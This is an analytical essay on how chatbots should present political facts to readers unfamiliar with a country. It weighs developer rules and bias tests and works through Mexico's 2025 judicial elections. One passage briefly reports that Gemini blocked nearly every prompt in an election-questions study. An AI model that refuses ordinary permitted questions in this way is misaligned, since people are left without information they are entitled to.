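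The trials comparing chatbots with web search are the hardest to apply to unfamiliar countries. Their participants could check what they read against years of British news, and the chatbots were answering questions about a country with an enormous amount of English text online. Outside readers often lack that background, and countries like Cambodia have much less English text online. The finding that people learned as much from chatbots as from web search is therefore a reasonable guide for an American asking about Britain, but it is much less certain for an American or a Briton asking about Cambodia.

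## How an answer should change for a reader without local knowledge

Outside readers seldom open the links under an answer, and many could not read the linked pages, so the answer itself needs to include more background. When a chatbot writes that "critics" oppose a court reform in Mexico, a Mexican can guess which parties, newspapers and judges those are, but someone in Manila probably cannot. A developer could have the chatbot give both people the same answer, adapt the answer to what each seems to know, or keep it short and point both to better sources.

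### One answer, an adapted answer or a list of links

The best argument for giving everyone the same answer is that people who know a country can check it for people who don't. If a chatbot gives a Kenyan and a Norwegian the same account of Kenya's cabinet, the Kenyan may notice and report a mistake, and the correction helps both. If the Norwegian gets a separate version, the people best able to correct it never see it. A single answer also leaves less room for flattery. Models already take opposite sides on the Aegean islands when asked in Greek and in Turkish, and a chatbot that tried harder to suit each reader might do this more often.

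The case for adapting answers is that the same words can inform one reader and mislead another. "The president's allies won every seat on the court" means more to someone who remembers how the president treated the previous court. A local reader doesn't need that history spelled out, but leaving it out can give an outsider a false impression even if every sentence is true. Foreign correspondents routinely add such background because their readers lack it.

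A short answer with good links contains fewer claims that could be wrong. If each claim had a 5% chance of error, cutting an answer from ten claims to three would lower the chance of at least one error from 40% to 14%. Anthropic takes this approach with practical questions about voting. When Claude users asked about registration or polling places for the 2026 US midterms, a banner directed them to TurboVote, a nonpartisan service for voters. Anthropic planned a similar banner for Brazil.

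Referring the reader to a site like TurboVote works for a voter who needs one official deadline. It is less useful to a foreigner trying to understand a scandal, because no similar site exists for scandals and the best reporting may be in a language they can't read. If a government controls its electoral authority, the official website may even be the source a reader most needs to treat with caution.

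A chatbot can combine the strongest parts of these approaches by giving every reader the same facts and the same weighting of each side, and varying only the explanation. The Norwegian might get an extra clause on who leads a Kenyan party, and both readers could get a link for any fact that may have changed recently. A developer could check for unwanted differences by deleting the explanatory clauses from both answers and comparing the rest.

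### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec contains especially detailed rules. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) tells models to describe significant viewpoints fairly, make the strongest case for each, and give each one attention in proportion to how widely accepted and well supported it is. On questions with no serious disagreement, models should answer plainly and avoid false neutrality. They should also search when their knowledge is probably out of date and give the same facts however the user words the question. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the document. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about their limits.

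The rules on politics are general, but a few examples concern other countries. In one, a user asks what a jirga is and whether people in Afghanistan still use them. The approved answer describes a council of elders that settles disputes, explains why communities value it, and mentions criticism of some rulings. The rejected answer recommends replacing jirgas with modern courts.

The approved answer is respectful, as OpenAI intends, but an outsider would need more. It omits the Taliban's return to power in 2021, which affects the courts and laws that exist alongside jirgas. It also doesn't identify who criticised the rulings or who considers jirgas important.

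Some of the most relevant rules are easy to override. Companies that build apps on OpenAI's models can instruct the models to argue for one side, and OpenAI concedes that users may not know about this. OpenAI's guidance on expressing uncertainty and its rule against avoiding sensitive topics both have the lowest level of authority, so even an implicit instruction can override them. A reader from outside the country could therefore get a more evasive or one-sided answer from another company's app than from ChatGPT, with no sign of the difference.

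Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists similar aims for Claude: to avoid unsolicited opinions, prefer neutral terms, and describe each side's views in ways that side would recognise. Anthropic tested six models with 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair approaching a topic from opposing political perspectives. Even-handedness scores ranged from 66% for Llama 4 to 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The topics came mainly from current American politics, and Anthropic acknowledges that it did not assess how models perform on politics elsewhere.

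Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies mostly on the model's judgement rather than on a rule for each situation. This lets Claude explain more to a foreigner but makes its answers harder for outsiders to predict or check.

Google's Gemini has the highest score in Anthropic's test, but the score measures how one model handled mostly American topics, not what Google wants Gemini to tell foreigners. Gemini has sometimes given no answer, and it blocked nearly every prompt in a 2025 study of election questions.

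### How sure a model should be before it drops a warning

OpenAI ranks possible responses from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. The ranking does not specify how much worse each is than the one before, and the size of each gap should depend on the reader.

Suppose the first four outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and a confident wrong answer costs the reader $c$ points. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, a confident answer is worth $4p-c(1-p)$ on average and a hedged one is worth $3p+(1-p)$. The confident answer is better when

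$$p>\frac{1+c}{2+c}$$

A local reader who would spot a mistake loses little from it, so $c$ might be 0, and the model should answer confidently whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. For an outsider who would believe the mistake and repeat it, $c$ might be 4, which raises the threshold to 83%. If the model has a 70% chance of being right about a fact, it should therefore include a warning for the outsider but not for the local reader.

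The model often can't distinguish local readers from outsiders. In this example, a local reader loses one point from an unnecessary warning when the answer is right, while an outsider loses five from a missing warning when the answer is wrong. Using the outsider's threshold for everyone is therefore safer.

The point values are invented, but whatever they are, the less able a reader is to catch an error, the more likely the model's answer should be to be right before the model drops the warning. This requires the model to estimate its chance of being right reasonably well, which is the harder problem. The four models Hung tested almost never indicated that they lacked a figure, and models like these would need better training or a search before such a threshold could help.

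### Eight changes to an answer

Most of the changes in the table address problems that tests have shown to exist, but the tests don't show that the changes would fix those problems for outside readers.

| Change | What researchers have tested | What rests on argument |
|---|---|---|
| Date the facts | Outdated facts are a common error | Readers will notice and use the dates |
| Separate facts from judgements | Little that is directly relevant | Readers will weigh each more accurately |
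| Name critics and funders | Chatbots often warn about outlets without giving evidence | Names will help readers who don't recognise them |
| Search in the country's languages | The language of the question changes which sources chatbots cite | The answers will improve |
| Include disputes inside the country | Answers often omit local events and actors | Domestic voices will give a truer picture |
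| Explain party labels | Models' left–right positions differ between countries | A short explanation will prevent confusion |
| Correct loaded premises | Loaded wording changes answers | Readers will accept the correction |
| Disclose a missing search | Models often answer without searching | Readers will check more when told |

A date should show when a fact was true, not when the chatbot wrote its answer. If a chatbot puts "as of December 2026" before a fact from 2024, the date makes the error more convincing. Even a correct date may not be enough. In one of OpenAI's examples, the approved answer to a question about Paraguay's population gives 6,972,807 for January 2025, from a website that uses United Nations data. OpenAI rejects 6,109,644, from the 2022 census, as probably out of date.

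Paraguay's 2022 census counted 6.1 million people, while an estimate based on UN data put the population at about 7 million in early 2025. The population can't plausibly have grown by 14% in little more than two years. Most of the gap must come from how the sources arrived at their figures, so the newer one is not necessarily better. A reader would learn more from an answer that gives both figures with their sources, which takes only one extra clause.

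When an answer separates facts from judgements, readers can tell which parts they could check by looking something up. In *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse*, Zaghouani (2026) argues that systems should keep factual checking, analysis of rhetoric, and moral or political judgement separate because each needs different evidence. For example, official records can settle how many people voted, but not whether a low turnout makes a court illegitimate. Facts and judgements can't always be fully separated, since choosing which facts to include also takes judgement, and Zaghouani argues for the approach without testing it.

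Phrases such as "critics say" and "experts warn" hide who is speaking. For example, the Friedrich Naumann Foundation objected that electoral officials, rather than ordinary citizens, counted the votes in Mexico's judicial election. The foundation is close to Germany's liberal Free Democrats and gets most of its money from the German state. A reader should know this when weighing the foundation's opinion of a left-wing government, but it matters less for facts that other sources confirm, such as who counted the votes. A careless description of a source's funding can also mislead readers, who may dismiss accurate reporting once they learn that a government paid for it.

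A chatbot can search in the country's languages and answer in the reader's, which would avoid some of the changes in tone that come from asking the question in another language. For Hungary, asking in the national language brought in more local newsrooms, but no test has shown that the answers were better. Zaghouani warns that local documents can also bring in local biases if the collection is narrow. In Li and colleagues' experiment, pooling rival governments' media moved answers further from Wikipedia's. A chatbot should therefore search in more than one language and identify state-controlled sources, though this takes longer and adds a risk of translation errors.

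An answer that quotes only foreign critics can make a domestic argument look like a dispute between the government and foreigners. It can also omit facts that people in the country take for granted. *Cuando perdimos el juicio*, an Aristegui Noticias article on Mexico's court reform, warns that inexperienced judges will probably follow instructions from political leaders, but adds that about 90% of crimes went unpunished long before the reform. An outsider needs both points, because whether the reform weakens the courts depends on how well they worked before. In closed countries, domestic critics may be in prison or exile, and an answer should mention this rather than present their silence as agreement.

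Party names and familiar political words can also mislead outsiders. Zaghouani uses the term "concept collapse" for treating political ideas from different countries as equivalent because they look alike. For example, Schaffer found during fieldwork in Senegal that Wolof speakers used *demokaraasi* to mean something closer to community solidarity and collective security than to a choice between candidates. If a chatbot translated a Senegalese voter's praise of *demokaraasi* as praise of "democracy", an English reader would probably think of elections. A few words of explanation can prevent this, but explanations can be slanted too. One chatbot might introduce a party as "left-wing" and another might introduce the same party as "populist".

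Suppose someone asks, "Why did Mexico abolish its independent courts?" Mexico still has courts, but people dispute whether they remain independent. OpenAI tells its models not to change the facts to suit a user's wording, and in its examples it prefers a brief correction to a lecture. A chatbot that accepts a premise may also search for pages that repeat it, as Gazzetta's audit of answers about Iran suggested. Distinguishing a false premise from a contested one is difficult. A chatbot should correct a false premise but present a contested one as somebody's view, because "correcting" it would mean taking a side.

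An answer written without a search often looks the same as one based on today's news. The product could automatically display a notice when the chatbot has not searched. This notice would be easier to get right than most warnings, because it would rely on the software's record of searches and not on the model's judgment of its own confidence. But readers might then trust answers without the notice too much, and chatbots still make many errors after searching.

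### Objections

Giving both sides a hearing may seem wrong when one side is a state that censors the other. OpenAI's rule is open to this objection because it bases the attention a view gets partly on how widely people accept it, and censorship can produce that acceptance. The answer should rely on the evidence instead. It should still report the government's position, attributed only to the government, because an outsider will meet it elsewhere and needs to recognise it. It should also mention the censorship. OpenAI's approved answer about Tiananmen Square, for example, describes a massacre of protesters and explains that China suppresses discussion of it, without presenting the official silence as a second point of view. Mexico is different because Mexicans argue openly about the judicial election and each side can publish its evidence.

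A second worry is that warnings will obscure the reliable information a chatbot can give. Many answers about contested reforms end with the statement that the outcome remains to be seen, which is true of nearly everything and doesn't help the reader. OpenAI suggests placing a qualification near the doubtful part of an answer, which makes it easier to leave the rest unqualified. A chatbot can express uncertainty about whether a court will be independent and still state plainly who won the seats.

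Length is a more serious problem, because each added explanation is another claim that might be wrong and people may stop reading. But an answer can also be too short, as Copilot's missing context in the broadcasters' study suggests. Writers can make room for explanations by cutting sentences that would fit any country, such as "The issue is complex and opinions differ."

People may also resent a chatbot that guesses how much they know. A Mexican in London who asks in English might be told who governs Mexico, and an American political scientist might find the same explanation patronising. The chatbot should judge from the question, not from the user's name, language or location. Someone who asks how *acordeones*, the lists of names that some voters took into the booth, affected the result already knows about the election. In a useful example from OpenAI about colleges in Rochester, the chatbot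 assumes that the user means the city in New York, says so, and offers to switch. Usually the chatbot doesn't need to do even that, because it can include a brief explanation for everyone, as newspapers do. An expert can read "Morena, the governing party" in a second.

### A worked example: Mexico's election of judges

Suppose someone asks in English, "Did Mexico's election of judges weaken its democracy?" The facts are fairly easy to establish. Mexico passed a judicial reform in September 2024 and held the first elections under it on 1 June 2025. International IDEA's *First judicial elections take place, but voter turnout is low* (2025) reports that voters filled most federal judgeships, including every seat on the Supreme Court and on a new tribunal that disciplines judges. Nineteen of the 32 states also elected local judges. Mexico News Daily's *Fewer than 1 in 7 Mexicans voted in first-ever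 judicial elections* reports that about 7,700 candidates competed for almost 2,700 posts.

About 13 million of just under 100 million registered voters took part in Mexico's 2025 judicial elections. The electoral authority estimated turnout at between 12.57% and 13.32% (Reuters, *Mexico's judicial election turnout likely around 13%, electoral authority says*, 2025). *Morena Candidates Sweep SCJN Seats in 2025 Mexican Judicial Elections* (Aylo, 2025) reported that candidates associated with Morena, President Claudia Sheinbaum's party, swept the Supreme Court. Candidates did not formally stand for parties, so linking them to Morena is partly a judgement, and a longer answer should give the evidence for it.

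Even sympathetic specialist sources can disagree on simple points. Aylo groups Mexico with Bolivia as countries that elect all their judges. Zissis writes in *Six Facts to Understand Mexico's 2025 Judicial Elections* that Bolivia elects the members of its highest courts and that no other country has judicial elections as sweeping as Mexico's. A chatbot that found only Aylo's article would probably make Mexico's system sound less unusual than it is.

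The government argued that the old courts were corrupt and that voters should choose their judges. Sheinbaum called the vote a "complete success" (Mora, *Low Turnout Mars Mexico's Bid to Elect Its Judges*). Torres (2025), a more independent source, described the vote in *Mexico's judicial elections 2025* as a historic shift towards democratising justice, but said its success depends on whether the new judges are honest and independent.

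Critics make several arguments that an answer shouldn't merge. Mora reports the fear that Morena will control the judiciary. Aristegui Noticias adds a concern about competence. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's objections are about the vote itself. It calculates that someone who spent 15 minutes on each of the 64 Supreme Court candidates would need 16 hours, before looking at candidates for any other court. A person could accept this last argument and still favour electing judges with a simpler ballot.

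Low turnout supports some of these arguments better than others. Mora takes it as a sign that voters did not share the government's enthusiasm. However, Reuters reports that pollsters had expected few people to vote because of calls for a boycott and the complexity of the ballot. Some people stayed at home in protest, others probably because the task was too hard, and others may not have cared. A turnout of 13% therefore doesn't mean that 87% of Mexicans opposed the reform. A Mexican opinion poll would be better evidence of what people think, if the answer gave the pollster, date and question. The question matters because people can support electing judges in principle without being satisfied with how the vote went.

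The rules have also changed since the election. A decree that took effect on 3 June 2026 moved the next round from 2027 to 4 June 2028, so that it would not coincide with the midterm elections. The decree also changed how candidates are chosen, how many appear on each ballot, and how and where officials count the votes (Ruiz Rubio, *Elecciones del Poder Judicial 2028*, 2026). Criticism of the 2025 ballot and count may therefore not apply to the next election. Mexico City's congress voted 46 to 17 to adopt the new date for electing the city's own judges (*Congreso de CDMX aprueba aplazar elección judicial hasta 2028*, Vanguardia, 1 October 2026). Even a model with a June 2026 cutoff would need a search to find that vote.

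A chatbot that did not search might write something like this:

> Supporters of Mexico's judicial elections argue that letting citizens choose judges makes the courts more accountable and reduces corruption. Critics, including legal experts and international organisations, warn that the reform threatens judicial independence and could concentrate power in the hands of the ruling party. Turnout was historically low, which raised concerns about the elections' legitimacy, and many voters found the ballots confusing. The next judicial elections will take place in 2027. Experts are divided on the reform's long-term impact. Whether it weakens or strengthens Mexican democracy will depend on how independently the new judges act and whether institutions can maintain checks and balances.

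A better answer needs only about ten more words:

> Critics say Mexico's judicial reform brought the courts closer to the governing party. The government says voters should choose judges because the old courts were corrupt. On 1 June 2025, Mexicans elected about 2,600 judges, with turnout of about 13%. Candidates linked to Morena, President Claudia Sheinbaum's left-wing party, swept the Supreme Court. Aristegui Noticias, a Mexican news site, warned in September 2026 that inexperienced judges may follow politicians' orders, but added that most crimes went unpunished before the reform too. You can't tell from turnout how many Mexicans oppose the reform, since a confusing ballot may also have kept people away. Rulings in cases against the government are better evidence of whether the critics are right. The next judicial election, originally due in 2027, is on 4 June 2028. I searched in English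 and Spanish on 5 December 2026.

The first version has only one clear factual error, the date of the next election, which was correct until the decree. The bigger problem is that it is too vague. Most of it could describe a court reform in Poland or Israel with a few words changed. It also leaves out who won, even though the winners are the main reason critics worry about the courts' independence.

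The revised version opens with the disagreement and identifies who holds each position, then gives the facts, with dates and a turnout figure. It explains Morena in five words, which is enough for a newcomer without annoying a Mexican reader. Aristegui Noticias replaces the anonymous "legal experts and international organisations", so the reader hears from a critic inside the country and learns that the old system also failed people. The sentence on turnout prevents a conclusion that an outsider could easily draw from such a low number.

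Mentioning the old 2027 date helps a reader who finds it in an older article know which date to believe. The last line records which languages the chatbot searched in and when. The question's premise needed no correction, because asking whether the election weakened democracy does not assume an answer.

The revision still lacks an opinion poll, and it points readers to court rulings without reporting any, although the new justices took office in September 2025. A poll and some rulings would be the best additions if there were room for another hundred words. The revision also gives no verdict. A user who wants one could ask for it, and the chatbot could then state which standard of democracy it was using, such as fair elections or courts that can stop a government.

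Like the individual changes, the revised answer is supported by argument, but it would be easy to test. Researchers could show the ordinary and revised versions to separate groups, each including Mexicans and outsiders, and ask them to sort the answer's claims into facts and opinions. If 50% of outsiders did this correctly with the ordinary version and 60% with the revised one, a study with about 385 outsiders per version would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Mexican readers' reactions would show whether the added explanations annoyed people who didn't need them.
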